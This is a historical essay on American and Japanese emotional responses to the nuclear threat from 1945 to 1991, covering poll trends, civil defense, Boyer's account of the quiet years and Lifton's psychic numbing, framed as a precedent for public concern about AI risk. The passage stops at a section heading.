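# Emotional Responses to the Nuclear Threat in the Cold War as a Precedent for AI Risk

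## The nuclear threat from 1945 to 1991 and the rise and fall of public concern

The Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union and their respective allies, began soon after the Second World War and ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. For most of that time both countries had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other's cities within hours. They never fought a nuclear war, but people lived with the possibility of one. They practiced for it in school, read novels and answered polls about it, and sometimes marched against it, though for long stretches they gave it little thought. Psychiatrists, psychologists and historians have argued since the 1960s about what people felt and whether those feelings made any difference.

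People now compare the Cold War with the present because some researchers and campaigners warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, much as others once warned of nuclear war. By advanced AI they mean systems that match or exceed human ability across most tasks. Skeptics make the comparison too. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor places fear of AI in a series of predicted technological catastrophes and argues that the public loses interest in each after twenty or thirty years.

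The fear of nuclear weapons is a useful precedent for AI risk only if the threats, the psychological mechanisms and the available responses are alike in the respects that matter. A nuclear war would have begun with a decision, or a mistake, in one of a few capitals, and a danger without such a moment might not frighten people in the same way. If worry about the bomb faded because the bomb went out of sight, the lesson may not apply to AI, which people use every day. If fear moved governments to act only when campaigners tied it to an agreement a few governments could sign, such as a ban on test explosions, it matters whether a similar agreement is possible for AI.

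### From Hiroshima to the end of the Soviet Union

On August 6, 1945, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later it dropped another on Nagasaki. The bombs killed roughly 200,000 people, according to HumanProgress' *Nuclear Arsenals Dwindle*. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. By 1953 both countries had hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing atoms instead of splitting them. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes them as roughly 1,000 times as powerful as the earlier bombs. Intercontinental missiles, introduced later in the decade, cut the warning of an attack to minutes.

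Both governments came to rely on deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that no attacker could bear. Deterrence requires each side to keep enough weapons safe from a surprise strike to devastate the other's society afterwards, and to convince the other that it would use them. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, gave the best-known public statement of the idea in 1967, calling it "assured destruction."

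The hydrogen bomb frightened people in peacetime because of fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions send into the wind. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) recounts that American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away, and that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. It also reports that in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to appear in wheat and milk, and scientists warned of leukemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

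In the summer of 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Berlin, a divided city deep inside communist East Germany. President John F. Kennedy gave a speech on the danger of nuclear war and the need to prepare for it, and his administration, facing many alarmed requests, distributed 35 million copies of a civil defense booklet. On October 22, 1962, Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had installed nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the United States would blockade weapons shipments until they were gone. This crisis, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, ended six days later when the two governments agreed that the missiles would be withdrawn.

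In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. More agreements followed during détente, the easing of tension that lasted into the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The SALT I accords of 1972 restricted missile defenses and, for five years, limited each side to the missile launchers it already had or was building.

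Détente broke down at the end of the 1970s. In December 1979, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and NATO decided to station new American nuclear missiles in Europe. Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, extended the reach of the American arsenal and called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Tension eased after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He and Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles. The Berlin Wall opened in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

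### Fear, dread, numbing and related terms

Writers on these years use the terms fear, anxiety and dread, which everyday speech treats as interchangeable. Fear is a response to a danger that seems present and specific. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, by the survey researcher Tom W. Smith (2003), quotes the political scientist Richard Neustadt as saying that Harvard students were "literally scared for their lives" during the crisis. Anxiety is more diffuse and lasts longer. In nuclear research it usually means worry as measured by a questionnaire or interview, not a psychiatric diagnosis. *Facing Fear in America*, by Linda Lyons, reports that around 1961, 11 percent of Americans told the Gallup poll that their fears of nuclear war or fallout made it hard to plan for the future. Dread is fear of a catastrophe that people see as uncontrollable and fatal. On the evening of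 Kennedy's Cuba speech, one couple moved their child's bed into their own room because, the father explained, it might be the family's last night alive.

Denial and numbing can both look like calm. A person in denial refuses or fails to accept that a threat is real, for example by insisting in 1962 that there were no missiles in Cuba. A person who is numb knows about the threat but feels nothing, even when accurately describing what one warhead would do to their street. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, made "psychic numbing" a popular explanation for public passivity. But some people may have stayed calm simply because they judged that war was unlikely.

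In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) argues that salience and political efficacy explain much of why a few Americans campaigned while many who shared their opinions did nothing. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind at a given time. In two small Illinois communities, the share of residents who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose from just over a quarter in the spring of 1962 to 65 percent during the Cuban missile crisis. Political efficacy is the belief that political action, whether individual or collective, can change the outcome. A woman who marched for a test ban because she expected the government to listen had more of it than an equally frightened neighbor who thought marching pointless.

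### Concern did not follow the number of weapons

From 1950 to 1965 Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years. In the results Smith collected, the share who said yes fell from 76 percent in March 1951, during the Korean War, to 19 percent by August 1959. It reached 53 percent in September 1961, the month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and was back down to 24 percent by April 1963.

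The 1963 figure is surprising because it came only six months after the Cuban crisis. People seem to have judged the crisis by how it ended. When interviewers questioned the Illinois residents again, as the crisis was ending and just after, 45 percent thought it had made war between the two countries less likely and 28 percent thought it had made war more likely.

Public concern reached a second high point in the early 1980s. At the end of 1983, according to the economics paper *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50 percent or higher. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29 percent.

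*Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table republished by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, gives yearly estimates of the world's warheads by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who specialize in counting nuclear weapons. Polls of public concern look strange compared with these estimates.

| Year | Warheads in the world | What American polls found |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 665 | 76% expected a world war within five years |
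| 1959 | 16,553 | 19% expected one within five years; 64% named war the nation's most urgent problem |
| 1961 | 26,647 | 53% expected one within five years |
| 1963 | 33,977 | 24% expected one within five years |
| 1965 | 38,458 | 34% expected one within five years; 16% named war the most urgent problem |
| 1969 | 38,274 | 2% named nuclear war among the two or three most important problems |
| 1983 | 60,882 | 52% put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more |
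| 1989 | 62,525 | 29% put it that high |

The "most urgent problem" figures and the 1969 figure come from Boyer. Expectation of war was highest when the world had fewer than 700 warheads. Between 1963 and 1980, while nuclear war disappeared from the list of national worries, the number of warheads rose from about 34,000 to about 55,000.

The pollsters changed their wording over the years, so poll results in neighboring rows are more comparable than those in distant ones. Warhead counts are also a crude measure. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had shrunk to 24,104 by 1980, according to the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) points out that the stockpile's total explosive power fell steadily from the mid-1960s. But this gave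 Americans no reason to feel safer, because the growth was in the Soviet stockpile, which increased about sevenfold between 1963 and 1980.

In the 1959 row, nearly two thirds of Americans called war the country's most urgent problem, but by August of that year fewer than one in five expected a world war soon. People can rank a danger first because of what it would do and still think it improbable. "Concern" therefore covers at least two judgments, how bad a war would be and how likely it is, and one can change without the other.

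Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in four decades, even though the number of surveys on the subject rose and fell with events. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Gallup series on the odds of war, which moved 57 points in eight years. It fits better with people's descriptions of what a nuclear war would be like, which were much the same in 1954 and 1982. Most of the rise and fall, then, was in how likely war seemed and how often people thought about it.

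### Boyer's explanation of the quiet years

The longest lull in public concern ran from the 1963 test ban treaty to the late 1970s. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons had multiplied in 1954 but dropped off steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but the one in the spring of 1964 drew twenty-five, and the group disbanded. Yet the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before.

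Boyer finds two common explanations insufficient: Lifton's numbing, and the influence of the Pentagon and arms manufacturers over public opinion. He objects that both were present throughout the period, so neither can explain why people cared in 1961 and not in 1967. He still treats numbing as a standing tendency, but asks what encouraged it or worked against it in a given period.

Boyer begins with the treaties, which made the risk look smaller. A former government arms control adviser complained that they were "cosmetics," grand agreements about trivial matters. Boyer thinks the public was more sensible than this complaint suggests. Fear depends on how likely anyone is to use the weapons as well as how many exist, and better relations between the superpowers had arguably made their use less likely.

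The weapons also became less visible. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed in 1967 that nobody can see, feel, taste or smell missiles in their silos, "and so we scarcely think of them." Once the tests moved underground, they no longer dropped ash on fishing boats, and they made much less news. The government played down civil defense, and novelists and filmmakers turned to other subjects, so people had even fewer reminders. The remaining vocabulary was acronyms and missile names like Poseidon and Minuteman.

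Meanwhile, officials were promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap power, medical wonders and plentiful food. In a 1967 speech entitled "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" he answered no, but never mentioned weapons. By 1973 thirty-seven nuclear power plants were running in the United States. Boyer suspects that hopeful images of the atom displaced frightening ones in people's minds, though this is the most speculative of his reasons and he offers mostly rhetoric to support it.

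Nuclear strategy had become harder to follow and more soothing. Civilian experts at institutes such as the RAND Corporation developed it using game theory and secret data, and few citizens felt able to argue with them. Their doctrine implied that if the weapons existed only to prevent their own use, the arms race might end in a stable draw once each side could be sure of retaliating.

Finally, the Vietnam War drew attention away from the nuclear threat. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important national problems, 63 percent of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned nuclear war. SANE, the leading test ban organization, had put disarmament ninth on a board agenda in 1966 and decided that Vietnam must come first. In 1969 it dropped "Nuclear" from its full name. The student radicals of the New Left had their own reasons for moving on. They found SANE stuffy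 and elitist, and their organizers in poor neighborhoods learned that residents cared more about garbage collection than the arms race. They also assumed that the managers in Washington, whatever else they might do, were too rational to start a nuclear war. Boyer calls this assumption a striking act of faith and notes that the deterrence theorists shared it.

He does not weigh these causes against each other, but three of them came too late to explain why concern first fell. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already describing a changed public mood in January 1964. The major escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, the reactor program accelerated only in the middle of the decade, and McNamara gave his speech on deterrence in 1967. These later developments can help explain why concern stayed low, but the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis, the treaty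 itself and the disappearance of visible tests are more likely reasons for the initial fall.

When Gallup asked Americans in November 1965 to name the country's most important problem, international affairs still made up 55 percent of all answers in Smith's tables. Much of the worry had moved from a possible nuclear war to the war in Vietnam.

None of the conditions Boyer describes lasted. American troops left Vietnam, détente failed, and in March 1979 the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania damaged the reputation of civilian nuclear power. Less than five years later, just over half of Americans thought a world war within the decade was at least as likely as not.

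## Civil defense and the government's management of fear, 1950 to 1963

During the 1950s the American government tried to control how much its citizens feared nuclear war, mainly through civil defense, the programs meant to prepare civilians to survive an attack. Officials thought that people with too little fear would not store food, learn first aid or volunteer as wardens. They also thought that too much fear might cause panic during an attack, or lead people to decide long before one that no policy was worth the risk of nuclear war and stop supporting deterrence.

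The best-known account of this effort, Guy Oakes's *The Imaginary War* (1995), argues that national security officials knew civil defense could not protect Americans from a real attack, but promoted it to build the moral resolve the Cold War required. The account relies on a distinction between nuclear terror and nuclear fear, which Strejan-Hamblen summarizes in *Exposed to Nuclear Energy*, a study of children's books from the period. Terror made people feel helpless, so they either gave up or became hysterical. Fear could be useful, because frightened people would act if they believed that acting would help. Officials therefore wanted to describe the danger vividly enough to get attention, and then give people something to do about it.

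Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, explains why deterrence seemed to depend on Americans believing that a nuclear attack would be terrible but survivable, and that ordinary life would resume afterwards. They could hardly be expected to accept the threat of nuclear retaliation, year after year, unless they thought they would survive if deterrence failed.

### The planners' fear of panic

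The Project East River report of 1952 was the fullest statement of the planners' thinking. The Defense Department and two civilian agencies commissioned it from a research organization sponsored by Harvard, MIT and other universities. It ran to 1,000 pages, a third of which became public the following January, according to Physics Today's *Project East River* (1953). The report warned that an attack would do far more damage than the public or even many officials realized. It also admitted that the size of the problem made people feel that any effort was futile. To counter this, it proposed dividing civil defense into smaller and smaller tasks until somebody could carry out each one.

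The psychiatrist Dale Cameron wrote the report's study of panic. He treated panic as "a working assumption" and recommended training civilians somewhat like soldiers, with realistic exercises and clear leadership. He also worried that crowds would attack scapegoats after a bombing, citing lynchings and race riots.

The Yale psychologist Irving Janis expected dazed and apathetic workers to be a bigger problem than workers who fled in panic. *Air War and Emotional Stress* (Janis, 1951), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined how civilians had reacted to bombing in the Second World War. Janis concluded that lasting mental illness had been uncommon in Britain, Germany and Japan, but that many survivors of the atomic bombs had suffered acute shock, partly from seeing so many burned and mutilated people. To prepare rescue workers, he proposed "emotional inoculation," which meant exposing them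 to small doses of the horror in advance, including color films of disasters and visits to the local morgue. He had poor evidence on how long the shock lasted, because for Japan he relied on interviews that an American survey team had conducted almost entirely before the end of 1945, too early to show what the survivors would feel years later.

Val Peterson, who ran the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) under President Eisenhower, warned a mass audience about panic in an August 1953 Collier's article called "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?" Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?* reprints long extracts. Peterson asked readers to picture their own main street in ruins and told them that panic might do more harm than the bomb. He wrote that 90 percent of all emergency measures would depend on preventing panic in the first 90 seconds, but gave no source for either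 number. A quiz let readers measure how panic-proof they were, for instance by counting crosses in a circle while an alarm clock rang beside them. The article then moved from terror to chores, the pattern Oakes describes, by advising readers to buy a battery radio, keep three days' food and water, and build a shelter.

Peterson was discussing the country's readiness on CBS television when one of his interviewers learned, live on air, that the Soviet Union had announced a hydrogen bomb test. The interview aired two days before the date on the magazine in which he recommended calm. The transcript appears in *An Interview with Val Peterson, Director of the Federal Civil Defense Administration* (2016).

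### What disaster researchers found

Peterson's main historical example was a riverside park in Hiroshima where, he wrote, crowds of new arrivals had pushed 1,600 people into the water. But the government's own survey of the bombing described the survivors in less alarming terms. Ghamari-Tabrizi, in *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War*, recounts its findings that people fled the fires and that thousands returned the next day to look for relatives. Most of the surviving districts had electricity after one day, and trains were running after two. In Germany, civilians under repeated air attack lost confidence in their leaders but kept working as long as they had something to work with.

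The Army wanted better evidence of how people react to disasters. In October 1948, a smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, had killed 20 people and sickened more than 7,000, and Army doctors were interested in residents who had symptoms without having breathed the fumes. They asked the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago to plan a study of the next disaster. Over the following years, interviewers from the center and elsewhere visited towns hit by tornadoes, explosions and floods. They found that survivors mostly searched for their families and helped their neighbors, and that headlong flight was rare. In 1954, Janis told an audience of Army cadets that there had been very few authenticated mass panics in the previous half century, all with limited effects. Science News reported the same conclusion to the public in *No Panic Foreseen in U.S.* (1955) and *Most People Don't Panic When Disaster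 Strikes* (1957).

People might still have behaved differently in a nuclear war than in a peacetime disaster. After a tornado, help comes from the next county, but after a nuclear attack the next county might need help as well. The researchers assumed that peacetime accidents could stand in for atomic war. Ghamari-Tabrizi calls this assumption the "Grand Analogy," and some of the researchers' contemporaries distrusted it too. The psychologist Donald Michael wrote in 1955 that the existing data were almost useless for predicting whether Americans would panic, freeze or evacuate in good order. The research therefore removed Peterson's grounds for being confident that people would panic, but it did not show that they would stay calm.

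The evidence was better for the other danger, that people would avoid the subject. At a conference the Army held in 1950, the physician Frank Fremont-Smith said this had already happened "in fairly high quarters." He thought the country had almost no civil defense plans ready because the officials responsible could not bear to think about what they were planning for.

### Duck and Cover and the schools

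The FCDA's first national campaign, Alert America, began in 1951 and aimed to recruit 15 to 20 million volunteers. Its centerpiece was three convoys of ten brightly painted trucks, which carried films and models of bombed towns and were advertised as "the show that may save your life." In nine months of 1952 the convoys visited about seventy cities and drew 1.1 million people, less than a tenth of the number of volunteers the agency wanted.

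Schools could reach many more people. *Duck and Cover*, a nine-minute film that the FCDA released at the beginning of 1952, featured a cartoon turtle named Bert who withdrew into his shell at the first sign of danger. It taught children to drop to the floor or get under a desk and cover their heads and necks when they saw a bright flash. The film was cheerful, as was *Andy's Atomic Adventure*, a comic book that teachers handed out in 1953 and that Air Force Magazine (2014) describes as soothing, upbeat and pitched at fourth graders. Some schools also gave pupils metal identification tags like soldiers', which were supposed to help identify children after an attack, including those who had died.

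Ducking under a desk was better physical advice than its reputation suggests. It could not protect a child near the explosion, but farther away many injuries would come from flying glass and burns to exposed skin, and a desk would have given some protection from both. According to one civil defense manual, quoted by Modern American Poetry, almost 70 percent of people a mile from the Nagasaki bomb survived. A mile was far too close to a hydrogen bomb, but hydrogen bombs also enlarged the outer ring where taking cover might help.

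The drills' effect on children's feelings is much harder to establish. Researchers seem not to have compared children who practiced them with children who did not, and apart from some questionnaires in the early 1960s, nearly all the evidence comes from adults' memories. Michael Carey, a former assistant of Robert Jay Lifton, interviewed people who had grown up with the drills. Some recalled having nightmares or suspecting that the adults' advice was useless. When Carey asked a Hollywood cab driver what role the bomb had played in his life, the man asked what role the sword had played in the life of Damocles, who in the Greek legend had to dine beneath a blade hanging by a single hair.

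These memories are vivid, and there is no reason to doubt that some children were badly frightened. But Carey's subjects were recalling their childhoods after Vietnam and Watergate, which had given them other reasons to distrust official reassurance. Their accounts cannot establish how common the fear was at the time, or how much of it came from the drills rather than from newspapers, parents and the bomb itself. Among adults, at least, the drills did not keep the expectation of war high, since it fell steeply between 1951 and 1959 even as civil defense exercises grew more elaborate.

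### Operation Alert and Eisenhower's doubts

From 1954 the government rehearsed its response to a nuclear attack every year in an exercise called Operation Alert. The 1955 exercise, held from June 15 to 17, was the first to involve the general public on a large scale. Planners imagined bombs on more than fifty cities, with 8.2 million people dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. Eisenhower, his cabinet and some 15,000 federal employees left Washington for 31 undisclosed sites. Reporters could not follow them and worked from a press center in Richmond, Virginia, where the White House controlled all the news from the sites. Television executives helped plan the coverage. They suggested a live presidential address to show that Eisenhower was alive and the government working, and asked to broadcast his closed-circuit exchanges with the sites, which they thought would be "most reassuring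 to the American people."

The following year's exercise lasted a week and simulated an attack on 52 cities with 97 hydrogen bombs. In Canton, Ohio, Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts played patients while staff emptied a five-story hospital in 45 minutes. Families playing refugees from St. Louis went to Wright City, Missouri, where they got stew, coffee and "hot corn flakes." Although the attack was simulated, George Meany, the head of the country's main labor federation, sent Eisenhower a telegram pledging the support of American workers "in this dark hour of our nation's history."

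After the 1955 exercise, Eisenhower privately told his cabinet that "all the ordinary processes by which we run this country will simply not work." He said survivors would have to live in something like one large, regimented camp. In January 1956 he wrote in his diary about a study of two possible Soviet attacks, one with almost no warning and one with a month's notice. American losses were about the same in both, limited by the number of Soviet weapons rather than by anything the United States did to defend itself. Afterwards the country would be "digging ourselves out of ashes." Yet Operation Alert continued, and the FCDA kept assuring the public that prepared families could survive.

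This evidence, from cabinet minutes and a private diary, is the strongest for Oakes's view that civil defense was propaganda to make deterrence tolerable. It shows that the president doubted what his own agency told the public. It is weaker evidence about the program's original purpose, because Oakes himself finds that senior officials still believed in the basic idea in 1953 and 1954. The deception, if that is the right word, therefore began several years into the program. The propaganda was also not uniformly soothing. The government published estimates of millions of dead, and Peterson told the readers of Collier's that there were "no safe areas."

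Oakes also objects to the logic of civil defense. Planners assumed that after an attack there would still be open roads, working water plants and employees willing to report for duty. He argues that civil defense was unnecessary if those things survived and impossible if they did not. But this treats the country as a single place. A town a hundred miles downwind of a destroyed city could have had running water, intact roads and lethal fallout at the same time, and its people would have needed to know to stay indoors.

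### The refusals in New York

New York State made it a crime to ignore a civil defense drill. On June 15, 1955, police arrested a small group of pacifists, including Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement, for staying outside in City Hall Park during a drill. In their leaflet, they called the drill a military act meant to instill fear and prepare people's minds for war. Day and a few others repeated the protest in the following years and went to jail several times.

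By 1960 others had joined the protests. Two young mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, helped organize a much larger refusal to take cover, and many women brought their children. Meisler (1960), in *Charade of Civil Defense*, reported that about 500 people demonstrated in the park on May 3. When 150 of them defied orders to take cover, the police arrested 26, apparently at random. Students protested at four city colleges and several high schools. An even larger crowd protested in 1961, and the government held no more Operation Alerts after that.

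Meisler's article shows that refusing had become easier because people no longer took the drill seriously. The authorities had approved the men's bar at the Waldorf-Astoria as a shelter, so its customers kept drinking through the drill. One Manhattan company declared its 400 employees dead and kept them at their desks. In Philadelphia, people hurried indoors when they heard the sirens from Camden, across the river, then mistook their own city's take-cover signal for the all clear and went back out. A Senate inquiry had found that the civil defense office in Washington, D.C., had never distributed 442,000 of its 524,800 pamphlets and comic books. The office's director conceded that when Eisenhower declared imaginary martial law during an earlier drill, his staff did not hear about it until the exercise was nearly over.

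Day's group thought the drills spread fear. Meisler thought a serious program would spread false confidence, until people taught to think in survival percentages found war acceptable. He preferred a farcical one because it was at least harmless. Both objected to how civil defense managed people's feelings, regardless of whether shelters would work.

### Would shelters have saved lives?

*American Civil Defense 1945-1984* (Blanchard, 1985) describes how the government's advice kept changing between shelter and evacuation. The FCDA at first wanted shelters. After the Soviet hydrogen bomb test, Peterson decided that the cities were doomed and switched to evacuation. American tests in 1954 then showed how far fallout could spread, which meant that evacuees might escape the blast but drive into the radiation. One plan called for them to dig trenches beside the highways and roof them with tarpaper.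 By the late 1950s a Soviet missile could arrive in thirty minutes, too little time to empty a city, so officials returned to shelters. They did not entirely give up on evacuation, and a 1959 guide for Washington gave drivers a map of escape routes and told them to abandon their cars if the second siren sounded.

In 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts, told Eisenhower that $25 billion worth of fallout shelters could prevent nearly half the casualties of a nuclear war. He declined to build them, partly because of the cost and partly because he was trying to ease tensions with Moscow. Blanchard, who worked for the agency then responsible for civil defense and had an interest in its reputation, reports that every government study published between 1945 and 1974 found that civil defense could save tens of millions of lives.

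Such estimates depended on the size of the attack and on people reaching shelter in time, but the claim that shelters were useless is no better supported. Meisler tried to prove it with the official figures for the three imaginary bombs that hit New York in 1960. Blast and heat killed 3.9 million people, whom no fallout shelter could have saved, and radiation later killed another 1.4 million. But the radiation deaths, which shelters might have prevented, were about a quarter of the total. Eisenhower's diary does not settle the matter either, since the studies he read concerned a country with hardly any shelters.

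### Budgets and the shelter drive of 1961

Congress never funded a program on the scale that might have saved that many people. In 1951 the FCDA asked for $403 million, including $250 million for shelters, and received $31.75 million. The shelter request is further evidence against the propaganda theory, since an agency that existed only to shape opinion would not have needed the money. However, the agency could not say what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save. Its first director had also said that complete protection might cost $300 billion, and opponents quoted the figure for years. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the money, saw no need to stockpile medical supplies because the country already had drugstores. Annual appropriations averaged about $50 million under President Truman and $65 million in Eisenhower's first term.

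Because they had so little money, officials told families to build their own shelters, but hardly any did. According to *One Nation Underground*, most Americans in 1960 had not prepared for nuclear war or even thought about doing so, partly because they considered it the government's job. Officials often thought it was up to citizens. This misunderstanding explains much of the apparent apathy without assuming that people were numb or in denial.

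Kennedy made a more modest case for civil defense in May 1961. He told Congress that it could not deter an attack or guarantee protection against the blast, but that it was worth having as insurance against an accident or an irrational enemy. Two months later, during the Berlin crisis, he urged the public to prepare, and Congress gave him the full $207.6 million he requested. His own officials called the alarm that followed "shelter mania." Salesmen offered backyard shelters, and a Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, argued in print that a family could rightly use force to keep its neighbors out. A bank clerk in a Denver cafeteria told a reporter for Time's *Civil Defense* that she would just as soon die as come out of a shelter and see the country desolated.

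Despite the excitement, Americans argued about shelters more than they built them. A common estimate is that they had about 200,000 family shelters by 1965, fewer than one for every 250 households. In January 1962, a new Defense Department pamphlet made fallout sound only slightly worse than a natural disaster. The Harvard Crimson's *Fallout Can Be Fun* mocked it by congratulating patriotic Americans on having suspected as much.

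Kennedy disliked the uproar and decided to keep civil defense quiet. He dropped the emphasis on backyard shelters and had officials look for space in existing buildings that they could mark and stock with food and water. By the time of his death in November 1963, they had found room for 110 million people but had stocked only 14 million of those places. Congress lost interest as the Berlin crisis passed. The Cuban missile crisis revived its interest long enough for the House to approve a shelter bill in September 1963, but a month later Thomas said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," and his subcommittee cut that year's request from $346.9 million to $87.8 million.

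## Lifton's psychic numbing, from Hiroshima survivors to the general public

Robert Jay Lifton came to believe that Americans felt too little about the nuclear threat, whereas civil defense planners worried mostly that they would feel too much. He drew his explanation from long interviews with Hiroshima survivors, many of whom told him that they had stopped feeling anything while people died around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing. He soon applied the term to the people who built nuclear weapons and to the public at large, though he had no comparable evidence about the public.

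### The 1962 interviews

Lifton was in Japan to study young people when he visited Hiroshima in April 1962. There he met Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist who had been studying the survivors, or *hibakusha*, since about 1950. Historian Ran Zwigenberg's *Nuclear Minds* (2023) opens with this meeting, which Lifton found "curiously unsatisfying." But Kubo made two observations that anticipated much of Lifton's later work. The survivors' ordeal had no clear end, because they feared that radiation might still make them ill and kill them. They also seemed calm, even when they discussed bomb tests, until something set off great anxiety.

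Lifton stayed for six months. As he explained in *Partisan Review* (1970), he interviewed 75 survivors intensively and taped most of the conversations. He chose about half of them at random from an official list and the rest because they had long been active on issues connected with the bomb. He then studied the groups they had formed and the work of local writers, painters and filmmakers. His book about the research, *Death in Life* (1967), won a National Book Award.

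Lifton looked for what he called shared themes, patterns that recurred from one person to the next. His method was good at finding these themes but could not show how common they were. Half of his subjects had been involved in the politics of the bomb for years, and all were recalling events from 17 years earlier. He also had no comparison group from the Japanese cities firebombed by American planes, so he could not separate the effects of the atomic bomb from those of losing home and family in any air raid.

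### What the survivors described

Lifton called the most basic theme the death imprint. Survivors had seen death on a scale they could not absorb, and the images stayed with them. Fear of radiation sickness kept the images fresh, so even healthy survivors felt contaminated and doomed.

They also felt guilty for being alive. Lifton learned that they preferred the word *hibakusha*, which means people affected by the explosion, because "survivor" emphasized being alive. He concluded that they doubted their right to have lived. The social critic Paul Goodman, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in March 1968, thought Lifton had greatly exaggerated the guilt. Goodman noticed little hatred in the interviews and almost no suicide, and thought the survivors were struggling to find any meaning in the world. He also found it odd to dwell on the guilt of the people who had been bombed.

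Numbing, which Lifton also called psychic closing-off, began during the disaster. Alvarez (1970) quotes his summary of the survivor's unspoken reasoning: "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place." Closing off also protected people from a sense of complete helplessness. Lifton considered it a useful defense if temporary, and compared it to a reversible, symbolic death that prevented a permanent one.

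Survivors needed help but often resented it. Lifton (1968) called this "suspicion of counterfeit nurturance" and explained that survivors associated being helped with weakness and inferiority. A more straightforward reason was that the Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission, the American research center in Hiroshima, examined them without treating them, and some complained that it was using them as guinea pigs. Lifton agreed that the commission should have offered treatment but called the protests an overreaction. Goodman thought the protesters understood their situation better than Lifton did.

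The last theme was the search for meaning, which Lifton called formulation. Some survivors found meaning in the peace movement, but Lifton did not think this was the only way, and he doubted that anyone left the experience completely behind. The sociologist Ishida Tadashi believed instead that survivors recovered by moving from "drifting to resistance," that is, by publicly opposing the bomb. But Ishida's own 1977 survey of survivors favors Lifton on this point, since most said they found meaning in their families and children, and only a few mentioned politics.

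### How other researchers understood the survivors

Lifton later wrote that nobody before him had attempted a comprehensive psychological study of Hiroshima. According to Zwigenberg, many people had studied the survivors' minds, but few were interested in lasting psychological harm or in treating it.

The first study began within months of the bombing. To measure the bomb's effect on morale, American soldiers, many of them Japanese Americans recruited from internment camps, drove through the ruins in jeeps and asked residents what they had thought about it. The psychiatrist who led the team, Alexander Leighton, was badly shaken, and Zwigenberg's *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* (2023) describes him as first angry and then numb. Leighton took up peace activism but did not return to treat anyone. In 1949, he proposed a worldwide network of "behavioral weather stations" to monitor hostility within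 and between nations.

Japanese researchers studied survivors with different aims. Zwigenberg's *Healing a Sick World* (2017) describes a study of 54 survivors that Kubo published in 1952. Kubo identified four kinds of reaction, including panic and a stupefied blankness, and concluded that everyone had slowly adjusted. He mainly wanted to use survivors' opinions to promote peace. The psychiatrist Konuma Masuho looked for physical damage to the brain and nerves. Japanese psychiatrists had trained in a German tradition that was skeptical of purely psychological injuries, and a physical explanation was plausible because nobody yet knew what radiation did to the brain.

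Zwigenberg does not think a cover-up explains the neglect. American censors suppressed some research, but they had relaxed their rules by 1949, and studies remained scarce even after the occupation ended in 1952. He also does not blame doctors for missing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a diagnosis that did not exist until 1980. Lifton helped create the diagnosis, drawing on his work with Hiroshima survivors and Vietnam veterans.

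*Death in Life* had a hostile reception in Japan. The 1971 translation had a title meaning "Life within Death," and critics thought Lifton was describing the walking dead. The poet Kurihara Sadako compared him to the Casualty Commission because he had interviewed survivors without treating them. In 1980 a study group of social workers tracked down the people he had interviewed. Most of the group had not read the book, which was out of print, and they worked from photocopied chapters. But Yokoyama Teruko, a Nagasaki survivor who counseled other survivors without a manual, said the book was "like a bible to me."

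Many of the critics were activists who wanted survivors to be witnesses against the bomb, and mental illness carried a heavy stigma in Japan, so their hostility does not prove Lifton wrong, though it does show that people can reject a psychiatrist's account of what they feel. The survivors and their advocates could at least argue with Lifton about an event they had all lived through, but the general public had no such event to argue about when he applied numbing to them.

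### From survivors to everyone

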